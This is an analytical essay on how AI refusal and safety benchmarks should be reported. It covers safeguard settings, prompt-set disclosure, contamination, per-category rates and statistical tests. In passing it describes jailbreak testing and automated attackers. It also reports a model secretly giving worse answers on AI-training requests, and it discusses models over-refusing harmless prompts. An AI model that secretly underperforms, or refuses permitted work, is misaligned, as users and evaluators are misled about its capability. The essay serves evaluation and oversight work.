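Attackers can also learn much of this by trying. In one of its tests, Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model and tells it when the safeguards have blocked a request, so the company evidently doesn't rely on attackers being unable to tell. When users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, an outside benchmarking group took only a day, according to paddo, to work out that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Such secrecy mainly leaves customers uninformed, because they have less time to investigate.

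Secret safeguards can also distort other people's test results. At first, Anthropic made Fable 5, without telling users, give worse answers to requests for help with training advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic switched to a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8 after a backlash. An outside tester who encountered the earlier version would have recorded a poor answer and attributed it to the model rather than the safeguard.

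The objection is stronger for system prompts, whose wording might show an attacker which instructions to undermine. A company that wants to keep its prompt private can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody could practically work out a long prompt from its hash, but an auditor who later saw the prompt could confirm that it was the one used in the test. Block rates for narrow topics might also point attackers to gaps, so a company could reasonably share those only with trusted evaluators.

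### A minimum list of settings

If there is room for only a few words beside a figure, they should state whether the safeguards were on and which system prompt the tester used. The full list fits in a small table:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and dates of the test |
| Access | The developer's API, a consumer app, another company's service or a local copy |
| Safeguards | On, partly on or off; which ones, with a version or date |
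| Blocked requests | How many there were, and how the tester counted blocks and fallback answers |
| System prompt | None, the developer's own or the tester's; the text or a hash of it |
| Conversation | Number of turns, whether each prompt had a new session, any memory of earlier sessions, and who or what played the user |
| Reasoning | Level of effort, with separate results if users can choose |
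| Sampling | Randomness setting, number of prompts, repeats per prompt and margin of error |
| Grader | Person, rule or model, with its version and instructions, and its agreement with human labels for each tested model |

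## How much of the prompt set should be disclosed?

Two testers could fill in every row of that table identically and still publish very different rates for the same model, because they sent it different prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) compares models on five sets of harmless prompts, all graded in the same way. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for finance, medicine and law, adds ordinary medical exam questions. These are the shares that two of Meta's open models refused:

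| Harmless prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| OR-Bench | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| XSTest | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| PHTest | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| OKTest | 21.0% | 15.7% |
| FalseReject | 48.1% | 31.5% |

The smaller model's benign refusal rate ranges from 0.8% to 48.1% depending on the prompt set. It refuses less than the larger model on OR-Bench and XSTest but more on PHTest, OKTest and FalseReject, so a publisher could put either model ahead by choosing the set.

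The exam questions can detect a model that refuses everything, but almost any usable model would pass, since most of the questions look nothing like a harmful request. A nurse's question about what dose of a drug would be fatal looks much more like one, and the 0.8% figure can't be used to predict how the model would respond to her.

### What changes the rate

Harm rates also depend on the prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of five harmful prompt sets and five graders. All five sets take their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, but changing the prompt set while keeping the same grader typically varied a model's harm rate by about 10 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Changing the grader instead varied it by about 16. One model trained for finance ranged over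 nine places in the ranking of 13.

The method of choosing prompts also affected how well the graders agreed. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench picked requests that a model could fulfil in a specific way. HarmEval kept prompts that a toxicity classifier scored highly, which selects for nasty wording rather than requests with clearly harmful answers. Changing the grader moved harm rates nearly twice as much on HarmEval's prompts as on the other two sets. Readers can't spot this problem from the number of prompts alone, so a sentence about how the testers filtered them would help.

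Refusal scores can also depend on the language of the prompts. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help and 0 for full compliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, or about 0.49 in the other three. It ranked sixth in English and tenth overall. DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better across all four languages than in English. A publisher that calls its test multilingual should therefore report each language's share of the prompts.

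Mislabelled prompts can make even a perfect model appear to refuse harmless requests. If 2% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect model will refuse them and have a benign refusal rate of 2%, which is worse than that of any Claude model in Anthropic's main table. Readers therefore need to know who labelled the prompts and what happened when the labellers disagreed. A majority vote, like the one used for OR-Bench, can leave disputed prompts in the set. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the hardest cases.

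### Prompts chosen because a model failed them

When OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks in 2025, it said that they were more challenging than its older "Standard" set, but also that their conversations were "representative of production data", meaning real use. A reader could therefore take a safe completion rate of 90% to mean that one sensitive conversation in ten goes wrong. OpenAI's card for Astra describes the conversations more narrowly, as representative of "challenging examples" from that data, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The later wording is much better because it makes clear that the set over-represents failures.

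This selection method also makes scores from different cards hard to compare. If OpenAI refreshed the set with its latest model's failures, that model's score would fall even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Prompt selection can also make one of two equally safe models look far worse. Suppose models A and B each give unsafe answers to 10% of 10,000 harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated. A tester keeps only the 1,000 requests that A failed. On this set, A's harm rate is 100% and B's is 10%. If B instead shared half of A's failures, its rate would be 50%. Real sets are less extreme, because models' answers vary from run to run and testers usually mix in other prompts, but the bias still favours B.

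B could be a rival's model or A's own successor. If B were A's successor, the developer would seem to have cut its harm rate by 90 percentage points with a model that was no safer overall.

OpenAI's results on biology give an idea of how much the choice of prompts matters in practice. These are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused or handled safely:

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
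|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks, "high risk" | 5.8% | 97.3% | 91.5 points |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | 66.2% | 82.9% | 16.7 points |
| OpenAI's refusal test, "severe" | 94.3% | 99.8% | 5.5 points |

Astra does better than Sol in all three comparisons, so it is very probably safer. But the improvement looks far larger on the jailbreaks, which were written to defeat earlier GPT models, than on the other tests. The tests also differ in more than how their prompts were selected, since the jailbreaks are disguised requests and SecureBio tested the models with their safeguards on.

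Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four sets of language questions, used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy ones, and ranked all the models on what remained. No model's rank improved on the questions that its own base model had filtered, and all but the weakest fell several places. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human labellers had disagreed. The models were small and answered reading and common-sense questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to refusals, but there is no obvious reason why its direction would change. A set of safety failures probably also contains many requests whose right answer is disputed.

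OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by saying when it selected the conversations and which models' failures it used to select them. Its card mentions only "our existing models". The selection favors Astra if OpenAI picked conversations that Sol had failed, but favors neither model if OpenAI picked them before it had trained Sol.

A tester who wants to compare developers can also collect failures from many companies' models. Gray Swan's public competitions, for example, have covered 147 models since September 2024. They keep the models anonymous, so contestants can't easily single out one company. The published description should still list which models each successful attack came from.

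### The case for secrecy

Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so that "they stay out of training data". MLCommons (2026) makes the same argument for AILuminate, pointing out that even companies with policies against training on benchmarks struggle to keep test questions out of their enormous datasets. It also cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, in which 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. That score covers benchmarks that became too easy as well as those that leaked.

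Leaked prompts probably affect refusal tests differently from exams. A leaked exam often comes with its answers, and a model that memorises them will score higher. A leaked list of harmful requests won't teach a model to refuse unless the developer uses it in safety training. This needn't be cheating, since a conscientious safety team will want to fix every failure it can find, including those on public tests. The model may then be safer on those requests, but its score will exaggerate how safe it is on others.

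Some prompts are dangerous to publish. Sol refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, and the model gave unsafe help on the rest. Production filters would stop some of them, but publishing the set would give attackers several hundred prompts known to get past Sol's training. Expert questions about pathogens could also teach a novice what to ask.

Privacy is another good reason to withhold prompts. A developer that builds tests from its users' conversations may have to rewrite them heavily before sharing them outside the company. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason and matters mainly when a law would compel disclosure.

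### Has publication inflated safety scores?

It probably has for some models, but there seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect on chat models' refusals.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen requests, using 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the models' training data contained the published prompts.

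The two groups differ in other ways, though. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or business, which may make it harder to detect. By Young's totals, about 500 of the published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points without any contamination. Qwen3Guard's gap is larger, at 57 points, but contamination may account for only part of it.

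Naphade and colleagues used language models to replace the public prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024, and graded the answers to both versions in the same way. In English, Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 0.91. One would expect uneven drops like these if some developers had trained on the old prompts and others hadn't. But the new prompts are also more realistic, and half of them add an appeal to authority. The researchers attribute the drops to the new prompts being harder, but their results can't separate that explanation from training on the old ones.

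*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does separate them, but for general benchmarks rather than refusal tests. It compared published questions with reworded versions and with new, unpublished equivalents. Among 47 models, contamination raised scores fairly evenly and so seldom changed the ranking. If the same is true of refusal tests, a public prompt set is still useful for ranking models, even when its harm rates are too low. I wouldn't rely on that yet, because Kimi K2 dropped from fourth to ninth of the 14 models when the AIR-BENCH prompts changed.

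MLCommons already has most of what it would need to test whether systems have trained on public prompts. It divides AILuminate's prompts in each language into 12,000 public ones for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. If the two halves are equally difficult, a system that does clearly better on the public half has probably trained on it. Publishing both scores for every system would show how common this is.

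### The case for openness

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public prompt set that its makers missed. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) released 5,717 Kazakh prompts in the style of children and teenagers, with English translations. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001, which the researchers interpret as evidence of safety gaps. But they also print one prompt from each of the eleven categories, and all eleven look harmless. For example, a model should answer a child who asks when breasts stop growing, what "extremism" means, or whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up.

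Readers can't tell from eleven examples what the other 5,706 prompts are like, but the set is public, so anyone can check. If the prompts were secret, readers would know only that GPT-4o refused fewer than three in ten "safety" prompts, and many would conclude that it was dangerous for children.

Openness also makes new research possible. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could combine five prompt sets with five graders because they had access to all of them. Publishing the models' answers also lets readers who doubt the grading check it without paying to run the test again. For example, Stanford AIMS's *SORRY-Bench* draws on 7,200 answers from 31 models, with each answer labelled by a person.

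The case for disclosing harmless prompts is particularly strong. They are unlikely to help an attacker, and disputes over the benign refusal rate are often about whether the prompts really are harmless. Developers could still train on disclosed prompts, so a publisher should hold some back.

### Between secret and public

A publisher can disclose part of a prompt set, or disclose it only to some people. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, has begun testing a Gemini model on benchmarks that stay confidential, together with outside partners. The main options give readers very different things to check:

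| Form of disclosure | Who uses it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | OpenAI, Anthropic | Whether the sources and coverage suit the claim, if the description is accurate |
| Released sample | Zaghouani and colleagues, alongside the full set | The wording and labels of the prompts shown |
| Public practice set with a hidden test set | MLCommons | The public prompts in full, but only scores for the hidden ones |
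| Access for vetted auditors | Google DeepMind and its partners | The auditors' conclusions, but not the prompts |
| Delayed release | Apparently rare | Everything, but later |

A written description of the prompt set should be the minimum, because it takes little effort and need not help attackers. OpenAI gives a good one for its GPT-Live voice models, and a reader could learn more from its few sentences than from a dozen sample prompts. OpenAI says that it generated the text of some prompts from its safety policies, converted them to speech, and concentrated on areas where it expected existing models to do badly. It also says that the scores don't represent all traffic.

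The description should also include counts by language and by type of harm, since a different mix of harms can reverse a ranking. OpenAI doesn't give a count for its fixed jailbreaks. The margins of error imply roughly 400 prompts in each category, but few readers will work that out.

A released sample lets readers test the description if the publisher draws it at random. If readers found 5 wrong labels in a random 100, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 2% and 11%. Hand-picked examples can't support an estimate like that, because a publisher will naturally choose clear ones. The publisher should replace the released prompts in future tests.

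MLCommons says its practice prompts provide transparency and help developers improve their systems, while the hidden ones discourage them from fitting a system to the test. Readers still have to trust that the two halves are alike and that the consortium keeps the hidden half secure, even from its own contributors. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists authors from Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, all of which make models. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can also take an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the official grader. MLCommons doesn't let them publish the result under its name, which makes it harder to advertise a lucky run, but they can still use it to tune a system before the official test.

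Hidden prompts can also be exposed during testing, because a tester who sends them to a closed model through its API is sending them to the developer, which could log them. Google DeepMind's trial is meant to address this by running the test in a "privacy-preserving environment". Its partners are the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the privacy software group OpenMined and AVERI, which works on AI auditing. Auditors with access to the prompts could also check the labels and see which models the testers had selected against. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that auditors examine where prompts came from and which items graders disagree about. The public would have to take the auditors' word for the result, so it matters who chose them and whether they can publish criticism.

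Delayed release avoids that dependence, but it comes too late for someone choosing a model now. OpenAI could start with its old Standard set, which has little value left as a test because OpenAI's models had nearly mastered it by 2025. OpenAI would first have to remove private details and anything still dangerous. For newer sets, a publisher could post a cryptographic hash of the prompts with the scores, then release the prompts a year or two later.

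## Should results be given for each type of harm?

An overall harm rate is an average of the rates for each type of harm, weighted by each type's share of the prompts. Changing the shares can change which model looks safer. Suppose model X gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests about fraud and 10% of those about self-harm, while model Y's rates are 5% and 4%:

| | Fraud | Self-harm | Overall, if 80% of prompts are about fraud | Overall, if 20% are about fraud |
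|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Model Y | 5% | 4% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

X looks safer on the first set but has twice Y's harm rate on the second, even though neither model has changed. The order flips when fraud makes up two thirds of the prompts, so it doesn't take an extreme mix to put either model ahead. An even split isn't neutral either, because a bank and a counselling service receive very different requests. If the publisher prints the category rates, the bank and the counselling service can each apply their own weights.

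If one model is better in every category, it will also have the better overall rate when both models take the same test, whatever the mix of categories. Comparing overall rates from different tests can reverse the order, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Say model V has harm rates of 2% for fraud and 8% for self-harm, and model W has rates of 3% and 10%. If V's developer uses a test that is 20% fraud and 80% self-harm, and W's developer uses one that is 80% fraud and 20% self-harm, they will publish overall rates of 6.8% for V and 4.4% for W. Readers would then pick W, even though it is worse in both categories.

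### Regressions that an average can hide

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, covers eight categories of harm for general users and six for users under 18. Its table compares the safe completion rates of GPT-5.6 Sol with those of the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model. The last row is an unweighted average of all 14 categories.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
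|---|---|---|
| Gore, general | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content, general | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Eating disorders, under 18 | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, under 18 | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 90.0% | 91.5% |

The average rose by about 1.4 points even though Sol scored roughly six points lower on gore and on sexual content, the two categories OpenAI names as exceptions to its finding of no statistically significant change. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the update had made ChatGPT a little safer in every category. Readers can also use the category scores to decide which safeguards to ask about. OpenAI says it applies an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, so the lower score on sexual content may not mean that people see more of it.

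Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, reported regressions on tests for users under 18, including the one on sexual content. Pooling the scores could easily have hidden them. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 97.1% on sexual content for under-18s. A six-point drop in that score, with no other change, would lower the average of the six under-18 categories by one point and the average of all 14 categories by less than half a point. An equal gain in any other category included in the average would cancel out the drop.

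Other people's summaries can also leave out such results. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on the October card, covers GPT-6's stronger resistance to jailbreaks. It also gives Sol's score for safely refusing requests about severe biological and chemical threats, which rose from 95.4% to 98.0%. It doesn't mention teenagers, so a parent reading it would have learned only about the improvements.

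One alternative to averaging is to set a minimum score for each category. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, requires a score of at least 95% on each of five severe harms. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but fell short of the minimum on three of the five harms. With an average, strong results can make up for such failures. A product that scored 99% on two of the harms and 94% on the other three would average 96%, enough to pass if the threshold applied to the average.

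### Splitting the benign refusal rate

Developers and leaderboards break down harm rates by category more often than they break down refusal rates for harmless requests. OpenAI's August card has scores in 14 categories for challenging conversations in which the model might produce disallowed content, but that part of the card has no score for harmless requests.

This makes the large gain on eating disorders hard to interpret. Sol may have become better at recognising when a teenager is asking for dangerous diet advice, but it may also have started refusing ordinary questions about calories or training for a race. Either change would raise the score, and readers could distinguish them only if the report also gave the refusal rate for benign questions on the same subject.

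Tests of a single subject, such as BioTIER and RefusalBench in biology, report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. Artificial Analysis could report both rates for each type of harm alongside its composite score, because its harmful and harmless requests cover the same types. Anthropic's main results include a separate refusal rate for harmless requests only for child safety.

Even a publisher that reports both overall rates can hide opposite problems in different categories. Here are two hypothetical models, tested on equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and hacking:

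| | Self-harm: harm rate | Self-harm: benign refusal rate | Hacking: harm rate | Hacking: benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Model Q | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Both models have overall harm and benign refusal rates of 4%. But P is overcautious about self-harm and too permissive about hacking. The overall rates don't show its developer that the self-harm policy needs loosening and the hacking policy needs tightening.

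### How fine should the categories be?

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses some of the most detailed categories of any safety test. Its 5,694 prompts cover all 314 specific risks in the existing AIR 2024 taxonomy, which draws on eight sets of government rules from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The taxonomy groups the risks into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into 4 broad areas.

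Detailed categories show what a test leaves out. Zeng and colleagues compared three other benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories and found that HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None covered automated decision-making, such as deciding who qualifies for a loan, although rules in all three jurisdictions address it. When the researchers gave models a fictional applicant's finances, most models made the decision without warning against relying on it. A lender could not have learned this from a model's good average score on HarmBench.

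Overall refusal rates for the 22 models ranged from 15% to 89%, but no model refused consistently across all 45 categories. Zeng and colleagues sent only risky prompts. Adding harmless prompts for each of the 314 risks would be a large job, and for some risks it isn't obvious what the harmless version of the request would be.

The main objection to fine categories is that they contain too few prompts to give reliable numbers. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. A common choice for harm rates is the Wilson interval, because it still works when there are few failures or none. If a model fails on a share p of n independent prompts, the interval is:

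(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. When there are no failures, p is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to:

upper limit = z² ÷ (n + z²)

With no failures in 50 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.84 ÷ 53.84, or 7.1%. With no failures in 1,000 prompts, it is 0.38%. The rule of thumb, three divided by the number of prompts, gives slightly lower limits of 6% and 0.3%.

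Applying the formula to AIR-Bench shows what each extra level of detail costs. The table assumes that the prompts are spread evenly and that a model has no failures in the category:

| Level of the taxonomy | Categories | Prompts in each | Upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 4 | 1,424 | 0.27% |
| Second | 16 | 356 | 1.1% |
| Third | 45 | 127 | 2.9% |
| Finest | 314 | 18 | 17.5% |

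The last figure is probably too optimistic. Zeng and colleagues began with 1,873 base prompts, about six for each risk, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in uncommon dialects or with an appeal to authority. A model that refuses a base prompt is likely to refuse its rewrites too. If the 18 prompts gave only as much information as six independent prompts, the upper limit would be 39%.

So 314 separate harm rates would mostly be noise on a test of this size. They are still useful to a developer looking for places to investigate, and five failures in six prompts would be alarming whatever the margin of error. For a published comparison, the second or third level makes more sense. Showing that a harm rate is below 1% takes about 380 prompts per category without a failure, or about 6,100 prompts for 16 categories, 17,100 for 45 and 119,000 for 314. A publisher can also divide its prompts unevenly, with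 thousands on biological weapons and a few hundred on profanity.

Combining the categories doesn't reduce the uncertainty about each one. A test with 50 prompts on self-harm and 950 on other subjects may have a narrow margin of error overall, but its result for self-harm is still based on only 50 prompts.

### Reading small differences

Published category scores often come without prompt counts or intervals. In OpenAI's August table, the extremism scores for six models are all 94.3%, 92.5% or 90.6%, which match 50, 49 and 48 safe answers out of 53. If the category does have 53 conversations, Sol's apparent drop from 94.3% to 90.6% is a difference of two answers. Sol's 9.4% harm rate would then have an interval from 4.1% to 20.3%, and OpenAI rightly treats the change as insignificant.

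The results for under-18s are harder to explain. OpenAI reports that Sol's differences from the GPT-5.5 models were not statistically significant, yet the eating disorders score rose by 17 points. With one answer per prompt and independent prompts, a gain that large would be insignificant in a standard test only if the category had fewer than about 50 prompts. But Sol scored 80.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 81.0%, and 50 answers can't produce scores only 0.2 points apart. Perhaps OpenAI averaged several answers to each prompt, or the sentence about significance is wrong. Columns for the number of prompts and the intervals would show which explanation is right.

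When two models have answered the same prompts, the useful comparison is how often each failed where the other responded safely, which is the basis of McNemar's test. Prompts that both models fail, or both handle safely, provide little evidence about which is safer. Readers often check whether the models' intervals overlap, but this is too crude because the models tend to fail on the same hard prompts.

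Suppose that on 200 prompts about self-harm, model X fails 16 times and model Y fails 8 times. Their harm rates are 8% and 4%, with overlapping intervals of 5.0 to 12.6% and 2.0 to 7.7%. Whether the gap is convincing depends on how many failures they share:

| Failures in common | Only X failed | Only Y failed | Chance of a split this uneven if the models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 2% |
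| 0 | 16 | 8 | 15% |

The harm rates are identical in both rows, but the first row is fairly good evidence that Y is safer and the second is weak evidence. Readers can't work out this difference in strength from two separate intervals. A leaderboard that runs every model on the same prompts has the data to publish an interval for the difference in harm rates, and should do so at least for models close together in the ranking.

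### False alarms

The more categories a publisher compares, the more likely one is to show a difference by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer comparing two equally safe models in 14 independent categories has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁴). With 45 categories the chance is 90%, and with 314 the developer should expect about 16 false alarms.

The simplest method, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 14 categories, a difference would count only if it had less than a 0.36% chance of arising between equally safe models. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also misses real regressions, especially in small categories.

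The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The tester ranks the m comparisons from smallest to largest p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally safe), finds the last one whose p-value is no more than 5% × its rank / m, and flags it and every comparison before it. Under standard assumptions, no more than 5% of the flagged differences will be false alarms on average. This suits screening for hundreds of risks, where a few mistakes are tolerable.

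A developer deciding whether to release a model should investigate every apparent regression in a category like child safety and repeat the test on new prompts, because missing a real regression is much worse than spending an afternoon checking a false alarm. Two equally safe models have at most a 0.25% chance of showing a false difference in a given category both times. Publishers also need to state how many comparisons they made, because a developer that tests 45 categories and advertises the best three can nearly always show a favorable result, even if its model is no safer.

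OpenAI's August card has a good example of such a follow-up. In long conversations with a simulated user, 90.1% of Sol's messages about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the June model. The score barely changed on the fixed conversations about self-harm. OpenAI looked for the problem in experiments with real users, found no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep investigating why the results disagreed. The experiments are reassuring, but they could miss a real regression because dangerous conversations are rare in ordinary use. Because OpenAI published the category score, outsiders know to check it in the next release.

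### Would category results help people misuse models?

A table of harm rates by category helps a school choose a chatbot, because the school can't easily test thousands of different requests itself. Someone planning a fraud could also use the table to find the model most likely to help, but they could find that out anyway by trying a few chatbots.

Zeng and colleagues have already published every prompt, answer and grade for the 22 models, which is far more than a table would show. The objection also hardly applies to many categories. Teenagers with eating disorders don't usually pick a chatbot for its high harm rate on eating disorders, and their parents are the people who most need that number.

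The objection is stronger for narrow categories of severe harm. Learning that a model is weak on "biological weapons" wouldn't help an attacker much, but learning that it is weak on one step of making a particular toxin might. As with block rates for narrow topics, a publisher can share such detailed results only with trusted evaluators, or delay publishing them until the developer has fixed the weakness.

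### When developers divide harms differently

Developers use different categories, so their tables can't be compared category by category. OpenAI's eight general categories include violent and nonviolent illicit behavior. AIR 2024 has separate categories for weapons, fraud and illegal substances, and Anthropic tests 16 areas of its own policy. A reader who learns that Fable 5.1 gives more harmful answers about drugs than Opus 5 can't look up the corresponding figure for an OpenAI model, because OpenAI has no category for drugs.

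Even categories with the same name may measure different things. Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm in OpenAI's August tests for under-18s, while the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teen version of ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made across several mental health conditions. Both results can be correct, because an answer can contain nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids and still fail to direct a suicidal teenager to help.

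A shared taxonomy would solve the first problem. AIR 2024 is a reasonable starting point because its categories come from company policies as well as laws. Another is Artificial Analysis's list of risks, which covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. Its partners include Scale AI, Gray Swan and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so testers and buyers may adopt the list before the largest developers do.

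Developers could keep their own categories and also report results under shared ones. OpenAI, for example, could keep its eight categories, label each prompt with the closest category in AIR 2024, and publish a second table with the results and number of prompts for each shared label. Some requests, such as one for help forging a prescription, belong in two categories, so developers would need a common rule on whether to count them once or twice.

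A shared taxonomy also needs grading instructions for each category, because shared category names alone won't make the numbers comparable. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of their 314 risks. Their grader's agreement with human labels was 0.86 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They cite 0.69 for an earlier approach that used the same instructions for every category.

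People can agree more easily on which requests belong in a category than on whether a model should refuse them. AIR 2024 lists erotica and political persuasion as risks because at least one government or company restricts them, but a developer may allow either for adults. If a report gives results for each category, readers who don't object to erotica can ignore the erotica results, which they can't do with an overall average.

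## What common reporting formats have been proposed?

To compare two companies' refusal figures, a reader has to find the settings, prompts and category results in documents that are organized differently and omit different information. A standard format would at least make the omissions easy to see. The two most detailed proposals are Evaluation Cards, for tests of language models in general, and STREAM, for tests of models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Both are voluntary, and neither requires a benign refusal rate.

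### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a checklist and a public website that implements part of it. They reviewed 52 papers on how to test AI systems and interviewed about a dozen people who run tests or rely on the results. The checklist's five parts cover a test's design, preparation, running, later maintenance, and publication.

Publishers comparing several models should use the same datasets, prompts, scoring, temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and access conditions for each, and account for uncertainty. They should also explain how their choice of models or test setup could have changed the ranking, and disclose any conditions that make the results hard to compare.

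Other items cover common problems in refusal figures. Publishers should explain how they classified refusals and partial answers, how the model they tested differs from the one people use, and how they weighted different kinds of error in an overall score. The item on weighting comes closest to requiring a benign refusal rate, but a publisher could satisfy it by explaining that its score counts only unsafe answers.

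Developers have rarely adopted forms that they must complete by hand, so software fills in the website's cards from existing databases. The site gives no grades. It shows readers which fields are empty and adds four automatic signals, all of which have limits when the result is a refusal figure:

| Signal | What the software checks | Limit for refusal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum answer length | Doesn't check for the system prompt or safeguards |
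| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry | Has no field for a benign refusal rate |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Relies on the reporter's own description |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than five points | Misses large relative differences between low harm rates |

The last limit is serious. Fable 5.1's harm rate was 11 times as high through the API as on claude.ai, but the software wouldn't flag the gap because it is only 4.86 points. A ratio or a test of statistical significance would work better for rare failures.

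The site's system for filing results is more promising. For each result, it records the family of tests, any composite score that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark and the metric. A publisher could therefore record a model's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions separately from its rate on the harmful ones. This would improve on HELM Safety's average, which mixes the two, and wouldn't require a new format.

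### How complete are existing records?

By June 2026 the site held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records had none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' had 17% of them on average.

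These figures cover what was entered in the databases, which isn't always everything the developer published. If a company states its temperature on page 60 of a system card and nobody copies it into the database, the site will list it as missing. The developers' score of zero is therefore good evidence that the information is hard to find, but weaker evidence that companies never publish it.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Much of the shortfall is due to the software. The site could import automatically written descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The median would probably rise sharply if the software described the other 424 benchmarks, even if their creators published nothing new.

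The site draws on results from 30 organisations, and its creators plan to connect it to Hugging Face, where many developers publish open models. They warn about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete card as proof of a good test. A complete card for a badly designed refusal test would still help readers spot the bad design.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting a benchmark test, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers got answers from the model, the results, a baseline for comparison, and the conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated graders.

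Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For an automated grader, for example, the minimum is to state whether anyone checked it against people or another grader, and full credit normally requires the rate of agreement. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer can't get credit for details in someone else's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

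They let a developer leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This exception would suit refusal tests with secret prompt sets.

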